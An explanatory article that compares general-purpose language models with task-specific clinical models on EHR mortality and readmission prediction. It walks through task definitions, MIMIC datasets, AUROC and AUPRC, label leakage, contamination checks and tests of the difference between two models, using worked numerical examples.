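# Comparing general-purpose medical language models with task-specific models on clinical prediction and report generation

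## What kinds of model are compared, and on what tasks?

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to die, return to hospital or develop a disease. A report generator turns a medical image into the text that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. Researchers have mostly built such tools by training a fairly small model on one task. They now also use large language models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the same tasks. These models were trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage, and they can attempt many tasks from written instructions alone.

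A specialist model is trained for a single clinical task or a single kind of data. A general model is a large language model built for many tasks, with or without extra medical training, and it can often process images too. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), an early comparison, tested models ranging in size from 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. It classified models by their training text, so any language model pretrained on hospital notes counted as specialized. If models are classified by task instead, a large chatbot with some extra medical training is still a general model.

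### What makes up a prediction task

A prediction task has five parts. The population is the set of patients or hospital stays it covers. The observation window is the stretch of the record the model may use, and the prediction time is when the model must make its prediction. The outcome is the event to predict, and the horizon is how long after the prediction time the event can occur and still count.

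Changing one part of a task's definition changes the task, even if the name stays the same. For example, three papers use different versions of "in-hospital mortality". *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) works through one version to demonstrate its software for defining tasks. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) uses another. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 large language models, 5 older text models and 11 conventional models, uses a third.

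| | Gupta and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues, coded records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Hospital admissions | Admissions lasting at least 48 hours | Hospital admissions |
| Observation window | Record up to admission | Record up to 24 hours after admission | The entire stay |
| Prediction time | Admission | 24 hours after admission | Discharge |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death in hospital | Death in hospital |
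| Horizon | End of the stay | End of the stay | None, since the stay is over |

The middle version excludes patients who die or go home in the first two days. The right-hand version classifies something that has already happened, and Zhu and colleagues label it retrospective. A record of the whole stay can also contain the answer, a fault known as label leakage. Zhu and colleagues also run a forward-looking version on notes from the first 24 hours.

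The middle version also leaves a one-day gap between the last data the model may use and the first death that counts. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) explains that such gaps give staff time to respond, assemble a team and fetch drugs or equipment. All three versions involve one prediction per stay, but hospitals may prefer a dynamic model. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a dynamic model as one that makes a new prediction on a schedule or whenever something like a new laboratory result arrives.

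Papers often describe these choices in too little detail for others to repeat them. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to rebuild the patient groups of published studies that used one public dataset. The attempt failed more than half the time, and patient numbers differed by up to 25%.

In report generation, a model takes an image and writes a description of the findings. Radiology reports have several sections, and *RTEX*, a system for captioning X-ray exams, uses the findings section as its target text. Evaluations score the model's output against the radiologist's original report, called the reference report. This standard is imperfect because the radiologist had access to more than the image. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) note in *MIMIC-CXR*, which describes a public collection of chest X-rays and reports, that radiologists at the source hospital could consult the reason for the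 examination and the patient's earlier images.

### Where the data come from

Four public datasets recur in these comparisons, and three of them come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive care there between 2001 and 2012. It holds records and written notes for 38,597 adults, and 11.5% of their admissions ended in death (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Its successor, MIMIC-IV, also covers the emergency department. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes admissions from 2008 to 2019. The current release holds data on about 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the data in plain language. MIMIC-CXR adds 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations, and each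 examination has a report.

The exception is *EHRSHOT*, in which Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) at Stanford released the coded records of 6,739 patients from all departments. The records include diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values, but no notes or images. The paper defines 15 tasks on them, from 30-day readmission to a new diagnosis of lupus.

### The specialist models

The simplest task-specific models use counts of medical concepts. Wornow and colleagues convert each patient's history into a row of numbers, with one column for how often each concept occurred before the prediction time. They also count each code toward its parent categories, so a code for one type of diabetes adds to the count for diabetes as a whole. A gradient-boosting program such as XGBoost or LightGBM then builds short decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the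 earlier trees combined. Models with the same name can use different inputs. The XGBoost model of Gupta and colleagues counts codes and ignores measured values, while Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, add numeric results and time bins to the counts.

For written notes, the task-specific model is usually an encoder classifier, a BERT-family text model that turns a passage into a list of numbers. After fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), it outputs a label or a probability, not prose. GatorTron, a strong and common choice, has 345 million parameters. Its training text included MIMIC-III notes, so tests on those notes risk contamination, where test material was already in the training data.

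A record foundation model is trained like a language model, but on medical codes. Wornow and colleagues released one such model, CLMBR-T-base, with EHRSHOT. It has 141 million parameters and was trained on the coded histories of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict each code from the ones before it. To apply it to a new task, they leave the model unchanged and train a logistic regression on its internal summary of each patient. The model's weak point is its vocabulary of 26,249 codes. When Hegselmann and colleagues applied the model to the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, they could match only 16% of the codes used there.

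Image classifiers output one probability per finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Their training labels often come from software that interprets radiologists' written reports. *RTEX*, for instance, used a labelling program to mark 13 diseases and a "no finding" category as positive, negative or uncertain in the MIMIC-CXR reports, and then counted uncertain labels as positive.

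Report generators join an image encoder to a model that produces text. For example, the developers of *CXR-LLaVA* collected 374,881 chest X-rays with only labels and another 217,699 with written reports. Because *CXR-LLaVA* contains a language model, the distinction between specialist and general models is not sharp here.

### Four ways to use a general model

Zero-shot prompting is the way of using a general-purpose model that needs the fewest resources. The researcher gives the model an instruction followed by the patient's record as text, and uses its response as the answer. This requires no labelled patient records and no change to the model's weights.

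Prompting with examples adds a few solved cases to the same prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights still do not change.

A researcher can also use a model's embedding of a passage, the list of numbers that represents it internally, instead of the text the model generates. Hegselmann and colleagues replace every code in a record with its plain-language description, one per line, and keep only the most recent occurrence of each. They cap the text at 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model adapted to produce embeddings. They then train a logistic regression to predict the outcome from the embedding, without training the embedding model on the task.

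Fine-tuning changes the general model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues try two forms on Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. In one, they train it to generate the correct answer digit after a prompt. In the other, they train it further on unlabelled patient histories, then add a layer that outputs a probability and train the model and layer together on labelled cases. Both use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

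### One patient, two models

When a hypothetical 71-year-old woman with heart failure and chronic kidney disease is transferred to intensive care with pneumonia, a model must estimate her risk of dying in the unit.

The tree model receives a row of numbers: age 71, heart-failure codes 3, kidney-disease codes 2, latest lactate 4.1, latest creatinine 2.0, and zeros in most of the other columns, which can number in the thousands. It starts from the average risk. In the test set of Gupta and colleagues, 7.7% of intensive-care stays ended in death, which is about −2.5 on the log-odds scale. Suppose one tree checks whether lactate exceeds 3 and adds 0.3, another checks age and creatinine together and adds 0.2, and a third checks for cancer codes and subtracts 0.1. If the total after a few hundred trees is −0.8, the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^0.8), converts it to a probability of 0.31, which is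 the model's only output.

The language model receives text. An instruction like the one in the Gupta study asks whether the patient will die during the intensive-care stay and demands a single digit, 1 for yes or 0 for no. The history follows, oldest event first, with the time between events written out:

> Female; born 1948; heart failure, unspecified; 14 months; chronic kidney disease, stage 3; 5 weeks; emergency room visit; 40 minutes; lactate 4.1 mmol/L; creatinine 2.0 mg/dL; 3 hours; transfer to medical intensive care unit

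The visible output is one character, "0" or "1", which is not enough to rank patients, so Gupta and colleagues use the probabilities that the model assigns to the two digits. If these are 0.36 for "1" and 0.54 for "0", dividing 0.36 by their sum gives a score of 0.40. Such scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match observed frequencies, so the death rate among patients who score 0.40 may not be 40%.

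### AUROC and AUPRC

Most comparisons report how well each model ranks patients. Suppose both models score the woman above (patient A) and four others.

| Patient | Outcome | Tree model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| B | Died | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| C | Survived | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| D | Survived | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| E | Survived | 0.03 | 0.10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how often a patient who had the outcome has a higher score than one who did not, across all such pairs (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here there are six pairs. The tree model ranks A above all three survivors but B above only E, so it gets four of six right, or 0.67. The language model ranks both A and B above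 D and E but below C, which is also four of six.

The two models differ in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual way to compute it is average precision, which takes, for each patient who died, the share of deaths among that patient and everyone ranked above them, then averages these shares. In the tree model's ranking, the deaths are first and fourth, which gives 1/1 and 2/4, an average of 0.75. In the language model's ranking, they are second and third, which gives 1/2 and 2/3, an average of 0.58.

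McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the exact relation between the two measures:

AUROC = 1 − mean[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean[ FPR(t) / F(t) ]

Each mean is taken over the scores t of the patients who died. FPR(t) is the share of survivors scoring at or above t, F(t) is the share of all patients scoring at or above t, and π is the frequency of death. For the tree model, FPR is 0 at patient A and 2/3 at patient B, where F is 4/5, so the second formula again gives 0.75. The formulas differ in the division by F(t), which gives a false alarm near the top of the ranking more weight than one further down.

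Many authors prefer AUPRC when the outcome is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, gives a simulated example of a rare condition in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32, and treats the lower figure as more informative. McDermott and colleagues reply that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the outcome is. They add that in a mixed population AUPRC can favour improvements for the group in which the outcome is more common. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the lower figure does not show that AUROC is inflated, because the two metrics measure different things. The critics have the stronger argument, but a ward that can act on only a few alerts a day has good reason to care how accurate the highest-risk predictions are.

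AUPRC values also can't be compared directly between tasks. In a large test set, random ranking has an AUROC of about 0.5 for any outcome, but its AUPRC is about equal to the outcome's frequency. The best model of Gupta and colleagues ranked hospital deaths far better than 30-day readmissions, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.775, yet its AUPRC was lower for deaths, at 0.333 against 0.556. Deaths made up 2.8% of the test cases and readmissions 21.2%.

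### Comparing models or comparing adaptations

The Gupta study shows how much a general model's performance depends on the way it is used. All rows but the last two use Mistral-7B, and every row covers the same task, predicting death in intensive care on MIMIC-IV.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.559 | 0.109 |
| Mistral-7B, classifier on its embedding | 0.778 | 0.222 |
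| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to generate the digit | 0.811 | 0.221 |
| Mistral-7B, further pretraining and fine-tuned classifier | 0.887 | 0.424 |
| XGBoost on code counts | 0.817 | 0.306 |
| CLMBR-T-base, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.406 |

Mistral-7B, a general model, ranks last or first depending on how it is prepared. Its zero-shot score doesn't show how well prompting works in general, because it is small compared with a model like GPT-5. But set-up also affects the performance of large models. On Zhu and colleagues' retrospective mortality task, adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.860.

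Gupta and colleagues built the language model that outperformed XGBoost by training Mistral-7B further, using about 85 GPU-hours on patient histories from MIMIC-IV and another 26 on labelled intensive-care stays. The further training used one hospital's data, and the resulting model outputs only the probability of one outcome, so it is now a task-specific model. The result is evidence that a language model can be a good starting point for building a task-specific model, but it doesn't show whether a hospital could simply prompt a general-purpose model instead.

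## What must be the same for both models?

One model may score higher than another because it predicts better, or only because its test was easier. To rule out an easier test, researchers use a matched test set, in which every model scores the same patients from the same information at the same prediction time. A sound test also needs inputs that don't reveal the outcome, test material that is absent from every model's training data, and enough patients with the outcome to distinguish a real difference in scores from chance.

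The clinical-notes experiments in *ClinicRealm* illustrate these conditions well because the benchmark exists in two versions with different main tests. Zhu and colleagues posted the first as a preprint in May 2025 and published the second as a paper in April 2026.

### The same patients

Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, compared four conventional models with GPT and Gemini at detecting coronary artery disease in a public dataset of 1,190 patients. They tested the conventional models on 238 patients (20% of the dataset) and the language models on 30 patients from a balanced sample of 100. With only 30 patients, each one changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so a few unusual cases could change the models' ranking. The best conventional model, a random forest, reached 92.86% accuracy, but the language models have no score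 on the same 238 patients for comparison.

The models also received different inputs. The conventional models received the original numbers, while the language models received short clinical narratives that a language model had written from those numbers. When Maliha and Kabir extracted the values from the narratives, an average of 94.61% matched the originals. Their sample narrative describes chest pain type 4 as typical angina, although "asymptomatic" is fourth in their list of categories.

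Even when both models are tested on the same patients, a language model may return no usable answer for some of them. Leaving those patients out would test it on fewer and perhaps easier cases. Zhu and colleagues keep them in and assign them a risk of 0.5, which they describe as non-informative. But AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked. If most survivors score below 0.2, a score of 0.5 puts a patient near the top of the ranking, which raises the model's AUROC if that patient died and lowers it if the patient lived. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost always gave an answer, so the rule mainly affects smaller models.

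Training and test data must also be split by patient. Many people have several hospital stays, and a random split can put one in training and another in test. A fine-tuned model may then have an advantage over a zero-shot one because it was trained on the same patient's history. Gupta and colleagues therefore keep all of a patient's MIMIC-IV stays in the same training, validation or test set. Zhu and colleagues treat each admission as a separate sample and describe a random split, without mentioning patients who return. Their statistics list one stay per patient for the notes, so the notes may not have this problem.

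### Discharge summaries and label leakage

A wrong date can be enough to cause label leakage. Hospitals assign billing diagnoses after discharge, so if a table lists them under the day of admission, the model receives information from the end of the stay. This error is easier to spot in free text.

In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues gave each model an intensive-care discharge summary and asked how likely the patient was to die during that stay. Clinicians write that summary after the stay ends, so if the patient died, it describes the death or the events that led to it. The prompt also included a sample answer that gave a risk of 0.90, partly because the patient was going to a palliative care ward.

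DeepSeek-R1 scored an AUROC of 0.976 on this test, and the best fine-tuned encoder, GatorTron, scored 0.915. Gemma-3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, reached 0.966 from instructions alone. It scored no higher than 0.635 for the same outcome on the coded records in MIMIC-IV. Notes hold more clinical detail than coded records, but such a large difference in such a small model suggests the answer was in the text.

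By AUPRC, however, the models scored about the same. GatorTron scored 0.714, DeepSeek-R1 0.696 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 0.717, all with standard deviations of about 0.1. For predicting deaths, the abstract's conclusion that prompted models "decisively outperform" fine-tuned BERT models on notes therefore depends on using AUROC.

In the published paper, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that discharge summaries contain "inherent temporal leakage". They now call the task document classification, which is fair, since sorting finished summaries by outcome could help with automated coding. They also report deleting outcome words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the notes. Deletion can't remove all the leakage, because a summary may still describe the withdrawal of treatment or lack the follow-up appointments a survivor would have. It is also unclear what the deletion changed. The preprint does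 not mention it, yet o3-mini-high has the same AUROC, 0.9745, in both versions. Either the notes already lacked those words in 2025 or the old score was never updated.

The project's online page, *Benchmark Results*, presents the preprint's discharge-summary scores as mortality prediction scores and does not mention the leak.

The readmission task may have a related fault. Using the discharge summary is legitimate there, because the prediction is made at discharge. But the paper's counts add up to the same 200 test patients for both tasks, and 17 of those patients died in hospital, so they could not be readmitted. The label also counts death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If the 17 are in the test and count as positive, they make up about a third of the 53 positive cases, and their discharge summaries reveal that they died. On this task, o3-mini-high scored 0.876, GPT-5 0.863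 and fine-tuned GatorTron 0.760 in the preprint.

The main addition to the published paper is a test of predicting a patient's risk of death during the hospital stay. As input, Zhu and colleagues used the physician and nursing notes from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-III admissions, joined in time order.

| | Discharge summaries, preprint | First-24-hour notes, paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-III |
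| When staff wrote the notes | End of the stay | First 24 hours |
| Test patients (deaths) | 200 (17) | 200 (20) |
| Text limit, fine-tuned models | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Text limit, prompted models | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 0.976 (January 2025 version) | 0.908 (May 2025 version) |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.880 |

On discharge summaries, the best model in the published paper, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.979. On the 24-hour notes, GPT-5 scored 0.898 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think scored 0.884. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GatorTron fell from about 0.06 to 0.028. The change of dataset could explain part of that fall, so the difference between the two columns is not an exact measure of the leak.

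The new test is much closer to a real prediction, but the main text mentions no minimum length of stay. If the test includes patients who died on the first day, some of their notes may record the death, and only the deletion of outcome words would hide it.

### How much text each model reads

The new test did not change the text limits. Zhu and colleagues cut the notes at 512 tokens for every model they fine-tuned or used for embeddings, and allowed up to 8,192 for every model they prompted. GatorTron cannot take more than 512 tokens. Clinical-Longformer, another encoder in the benchmark, had the same 512-token limit even though it can take 4,096.

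In ordinary English, 512 tokens come to fewer than 400 words. A discharge summary usually opens with the reason for admission and the patient's history, and describes the hospital stay and the patient's condition at discharge much later. If the text was truncated from the end, as it is by default in most software, GatorTron received only the opening, while the prompted models received the ending as well. The leak would then have reached mainly the prompted models, so using the same document for every model would not have made it harmless.

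The same concern applies to the 24-hour notes. Truncating the notes at 512 tokens may leave an encoder with only the first one or two, while a prompted model can process up to 16 times as much text, including the later nursing notes that record whether the patient responded to treatment. DeepSeek-R1's lead may come from using the text better, from having more of it, or from both, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

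The simplest way to separate them is to run the prompted models again on the same 512 tokens. Another is to pass the whole text through the encoder in 512-token pieces and combine the results. A third is to give Clinical-Longformer and the prompted models the same 4,096 tokens. It is also useful to test each model on as much text as it can read, because a hospital has good reason to value a model that can read a whole chart. That test compares complete systems, so an equal-length test is still needed to show where the advantage comes from.

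Gupta and colleagues matched input length by event in their study of coded records. Their language models accept 16,000 tokens and their code-based models accept 2,048 events, so a fixed number of tokens would cover different amounts of a patient's record in each. For each patient, they kept the most recent events that fit within both limits, along with the demographic details, and gave every model that same set in its own format.

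Giving both models the same patient history can leave part of the code-based model's window unused. The 16,000 tokens hold 2,048 events only if events average fewer than eight tokens, and a written-out diagnosis with a time interval can easily take more. At 12 tokens per event, the shared history would contain about 1,333 events, leaving about a third of that window unused. For patients with long records, the comparison would then be weak evidence of how well the code-based model performs with its full window.

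The method did not cover two models. BioClinical ModernBERT, an encoder for medical text, is limited to 8,192 tokens, and CLMBR-T, Stanford's foundation model for health records, is limited to 496. Only 79.4% of event occurrences in MIMIC-IV could be mapped to CLMBR-T's vocabulary, and the rest were lost. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe its result as a test of transfer under partial vocabulary alignment, not as a fully matched comparison.

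Two models can be given the same events and still receive different information, because each converts the events to its own format. In that study, the language model used laboratory values, but the XGBoost model did not. Removing those values lowered the language model's AUROC on all four tasks. A baseline that could also use them would have matched the language model's inputs more closely.

### Contamination

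A model may also have been trained on the test answers. Johnson, Pollard and Mark released the current version of MIMIC-III in September 2016 (*MIMIC-III Clinical Database*, 2016), before any of the language models in *ClinicRealm* existed. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues released version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV in October 2024 (*MIMIC-IV*, 2024), but the discharge summaries in *ClinicRealm* come from a 2023 release.

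Zhu and colleagues address possible contamination with a timeline in their supplement. A timeline can rule out contamination only if the dataset appeared after a model's training text ended, so it can't rule it out for MIMIC-III with any of these models. The access rules offer better protection. Both datasets require credentialed access, which keeps ordinary web crawlers from reaching the files, although users may still post excerpts in papers or code repositories.

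Researchers can also send test notes to a developer when they query its model. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service for the preprint. For the published paper, they report running all models locally except OpenAI's, which they used through a secure Microsoft service with human review switched off.

The known contamination in *ClinicRealm* affects the specialist models. Like GatorTron, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer were pretrained on text that included MIMIC-III notes. Those notes may include the discharge summaries of patients in the 24-hour test, in which case the encoders were trained on text describing how those stays ended. Zhu and colleagues could not remove the overlap because the developers did not document which patients they had used, so they treat the encoders' scores as an optimistic upper bound. Using MIMIC-IV would reduce the overlap but not eliminate it,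 since the two datasets come from the same hospital and both cover 2008 to 2012.

So the 24-hour test has one known bias that favours the encoders and another, the text limit, that favours the prompted models. Nobody has measured either bias, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

How researchers test for contamination depends on what the developer has released. If the training text is public, they can break each test note into short runs of words and search the training text for exact matches. This is the most direct test, though it misses paraphrases.

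If only the model's weights are public, they can measure how well the model predicts the test note word by word. The usual measure is the average loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the note, and p is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Text that a model has seen many times tends to have a lower loss. The researcher compares the loss on the test notes with the loss on similar notes that the model cannot have seen. The two groups must match in hospital, period and style, because otherwise a low loss may only mean that the notes are formulaic.

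A third test needs only the model's output. The researcher supplies the first half of a note and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence of contamination, but the lack of one proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

A fourth approach compares a model's performance on material from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of recent clinical cases, reports a significant drop after the cutoff, clearest for GPT-5. The model may have memorised the older cases, or it may lack recent medical knowledge. The approach also requires new hospital notes, so it doesn't work with MIMIC-III, whose patients all predate every language model.

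Any of these detectors can be wrong, and checking one requires a model whose training data are known. Fu's University of Washington thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) in the Clinical Domain*, reviews the methods and tests them on open models of that kind.

Most of this work is impossible with closed models. Their developers do not publish the training text, and an online service may not return the probabilities of a passage that the user supplies. It may also block long verbatim output, so a model could pass the completion test even if it has memorised the text. The model can also change. Zhu and colleagues queried GPT-4o and GPT-5 under names ending in "latest", which point to the current version, so a later contamination test might examine a different model. For closed models, the best safeguard is a test set of notes that were written after the model's release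 and have never left the hospital.

### How many deaths a comparison needs

Suppose that the 24-hour test had no other faults. Its 200 patients include only 20 deaths, and a different 200 patients from the same hospital would have given different scores. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates how much an AUROC varies from sample to sample:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (d × s)

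Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

SE is the standard error, A the AUROC, d the number of deaths and s the number of survivors. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random patients who died both rank above one random survivor, and Q₂ estimates the chance that one random patient who died ranks above two random survivors.

With A = 0.90, d = 20 and s = 180, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The standard error is the square root of 7.88/3,600, or 0.047, so a 95% interval around a score of 0.90 runs from about 0.81 to 0.99.

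Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths. With 20 deaths and an unlimited number of survivors, the standard error would still be 0.046. With 40 deaths and 160 survivors, it would be 0.034. A study of a rare outcome can therefore be too small even with thousands of patients.

Both models scored the same patients, so their errors partly move together. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates and both have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is

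SE(difference) = SE × √(2 × (1 − r))

Even at a correlation of r = 0.8, which is high for two such different models, the standard error of the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GatorTron is 0.030. The observed gap is 0.028, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. The correlation would have to exceed 0.95 for the gap to be statistically significant.

The formula is approximate and can overestimate the uncertainty. It gives 0.047 for GatorTron on the discharge summaries, whereas Zhu and colleagues got 0.034 by resampling. If 0.034 is the right figure for both models here, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.022, and the gap is still only 1.3 standard errors.

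DeepSeek-R1 was also the best of many prompted models on this test, and the top score in a large group tends to be partly luck. GPT-5 beat GatorTron by 0.018, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think beat it by only 0.005. A safer reading is that several general models did about as well as an encoder fine-tuned on 8,750 cases, and may have done better, which is still notable because they were given no labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues make the less cautious claim that DeepSeek-R1's result is a significant improvement.

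A test set with the same death rate would need about 180 deaths among 1,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.028 at r = 0.8. The training and validation sets contained another 986 deaths, so there was enough data for a test set of that size. The test set was probably kept small because the largest models are expensive to run.

### Testing the difference between two models

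When two models have scored the same patients, a paired test of the difference between them is a better comparison than two separate confidence intervals. Separate intervals don't account for the errors the models share, so they can overlap even when one model is reliably better.

The paired bootstrap uses resampling to estimate a confidence interval for the difference between two models' AUROCs. The researcher draws 200 patients at random with replacement from a test set of 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and records the difference between the two models' AUROCs on that draw. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the recorded differences forms the interval. If it includes zero, the researcher can't tell from this test set which model is better. An unusually hard patient lowers both AUROCs in the same draw, so much of that patient's effect cancels out of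 the difference.

Zhu and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples for each experiment and reported an interval for each model. Those intervals do not show how much the difference between the models varies. With only 100 samples, the lower end of a 95% interval also depends on the two or three lowest results.

The DeLong test reaches a similar answer without resampling. For each patient who died, it takes the share of survivors whom the model ranked lower. For each survivor, it takes the share of deaths ranked higher. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. These are the shares for the five patients scored earlier by a tree model and a language model:

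| Patient | Outcome | Tree model | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | Died | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| C | Survived | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | Survived | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| E | Survived | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences average zero in both groups because both models have an AUROC of 0.67. The test measures how much the differences vary. Among the two patients who died, the variance is 2/9, and dividing it by two gives 0.111. Among the three survivors, the variance is 1/4, and dividing it by three gives 0.083. The sum is 0.194, and its square root, 0.44, is the standard error of the difference. With only five patients, the test could miss a true gap of almost any size. In a real study, the researcher divides the observed gap by its standard error, and a result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. The calculation relies on a large-sample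 approximation, so it is least reliable when there are few outcomes.

Both methods treat the rows of the test set as independent. When one patient contributes several stays, the researcher should resample patients and keep their stays together, or the interval will be too narrow.

A large test set makes these problems much smaller. Gupta and colleagues had between 715 and 11,480 positive cases per task. With 715 deaths among 9,343 intensive-care stays, the Hanley–McNeil standard error for their best model is about 0.008. A gap of 0.026, close to the one in *ClinicRealm*, would then be more than four standard errors of the difference, assuming the same correlation. They also averaged results over three training runs with different random seeds, because a fine-tuned model's score varies between runs. No statistical test on a single set of predictions can detect that variation.

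## Which opponent should each model face?

A general model can score higher or lower than a task-specific model on the same test patients, depending on which baseline is chosen. In *ClinicRealm*'s coded-record experiment, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.860 for predicting death in hospital. On the same 200 MIMIC-IV patients, one fully trained specialist model scored 0.646 and another 0.943.

### Ten patients or 8,750

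Zhu and colleagues gave every model in this experiment daily values for 17 bedside variables from the whole stay, including heart rate, blood pressure and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score for consciousness). They trained each conventional model twice, once on ten patients, five of whom died, and once on all 8,750 training patients, 722 of whom died. They did not train GPT-4o, but its best prompt included one solved case, a stable 52-year-old woman with a risk of 0.3.

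The preprint by Zhu and colleagues gives both scores for each conventional model. AdaCare is a small neural network designed for health records, and an LSTM is an older, general-purpose network for sequences.

| Model | AUROC, 10 patients | AUROC, 8,750 patients | AUPRC, 10 patients | AUPRC, 8,750 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCare | 0.800 | 0.943 | 0.549 | 0.819 |
| LSTM | 0.564 | 0.931 | 0.165 | 0.762 |
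| CatBoost | 0.622 | 0.712 | 0.195 | 0.283 |
| XGBoost | 0.558 | 0.646 | 0.108 | 0.177 |
| Single decision tree | 0.595 | 0.518 | 0.120 | 0.105 |

GPT-4o had a higher AUROC than every model trained on ten patients, but a lower one than AdaCare trained on the full data. The pattern was the same for readmission, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.739, compared with 0.703 for the best model trained on ten patients and 0.825 for the best model trained on the full data.

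GPT-4o's win over the ten-patient models is uncertain. Its AUPRC for death was 0.422, below the 0.549 that AdaCare reached with ten patients. Both figures have standard deviations of about 0.1 because only 17 of the test patients died, so the order could easily change in another sample.

The ten-patient scores also depend on which ten patients the researchers drew. Their bootstrap resamples only the test patients, so the reported uncertainty excludes variation from the choice of training patients. The training settings may also have limited the networks' performance. The paper describes batches of 256 patients and at most 50 passes through the data. If the same settings applied to the small runs, ten patients made up a single batch, and each network adjusted its weights at most 50 times, compared with up to about 1,750 times on the full data. A fairer test would repeat the training on many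 different sets of ten patients, with settings chosen for small samples.

The full budget represents a hospital that has kept electronic records for some years and already knows which patients died, so it needn't pay anyone to label them. The ten-patient budget represents a rare condition, the first weeks of a new disease, or an outcome that a clinician can only establish by reading charts. Death in a general hospital fits none of these cases, so the comparison with fully trained models is more realistic for this outcome.

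Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models are promising for emerging diseases. Their second dataset holds the records of 485 COVID-19 patients admitted to Tongji Hospital during the first outbreak. On these records, CatBoost trained on ten patients scored 0.994, while GPT-4o's best score in the preprint was 0.968. The task was easy because the records again ran to the end of the stay, but the result doesn't support the idea that a general model is better when cases are few.

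Most hospitals that build a model for an uncommon outcome have between ten and several thousand cases. *ClinicRealm* has no MIMIC-IV results in that range, so it can't show how many labelled patients a task-specific model needs on that dataset to outperform a prompted model. The full COVID-19 training set, with 140 patients, is within the range, but CatBoost already outperformed GPT-4o when trained on ten.

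### Two scores for XGBoost

If XGBoost, trained on the full data, had been the only baseline, GPT-4o would have won by 0.21. But Gupta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.868 for XGBoost in predicting hospital mortality, also in MIMIC-IV, though the two studies used quite different tasks.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in the test set | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Training cases (deaths) | 8,750 (722) | 279,117 (8,061) |
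| Prediction time | Discharge | Admission |
| Inputs | Measured values of 17 variables | Counts of about 15,000 possible codes, without values |
| XGBoost AUROC | 0.646 | 0.868 |

The prediction time should have favoured the lower score, because a record that runs to discharge includes the patient's final days. Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap of 0.22, since the bootstrap standard deviation of the 0.646 score is about 0.05.

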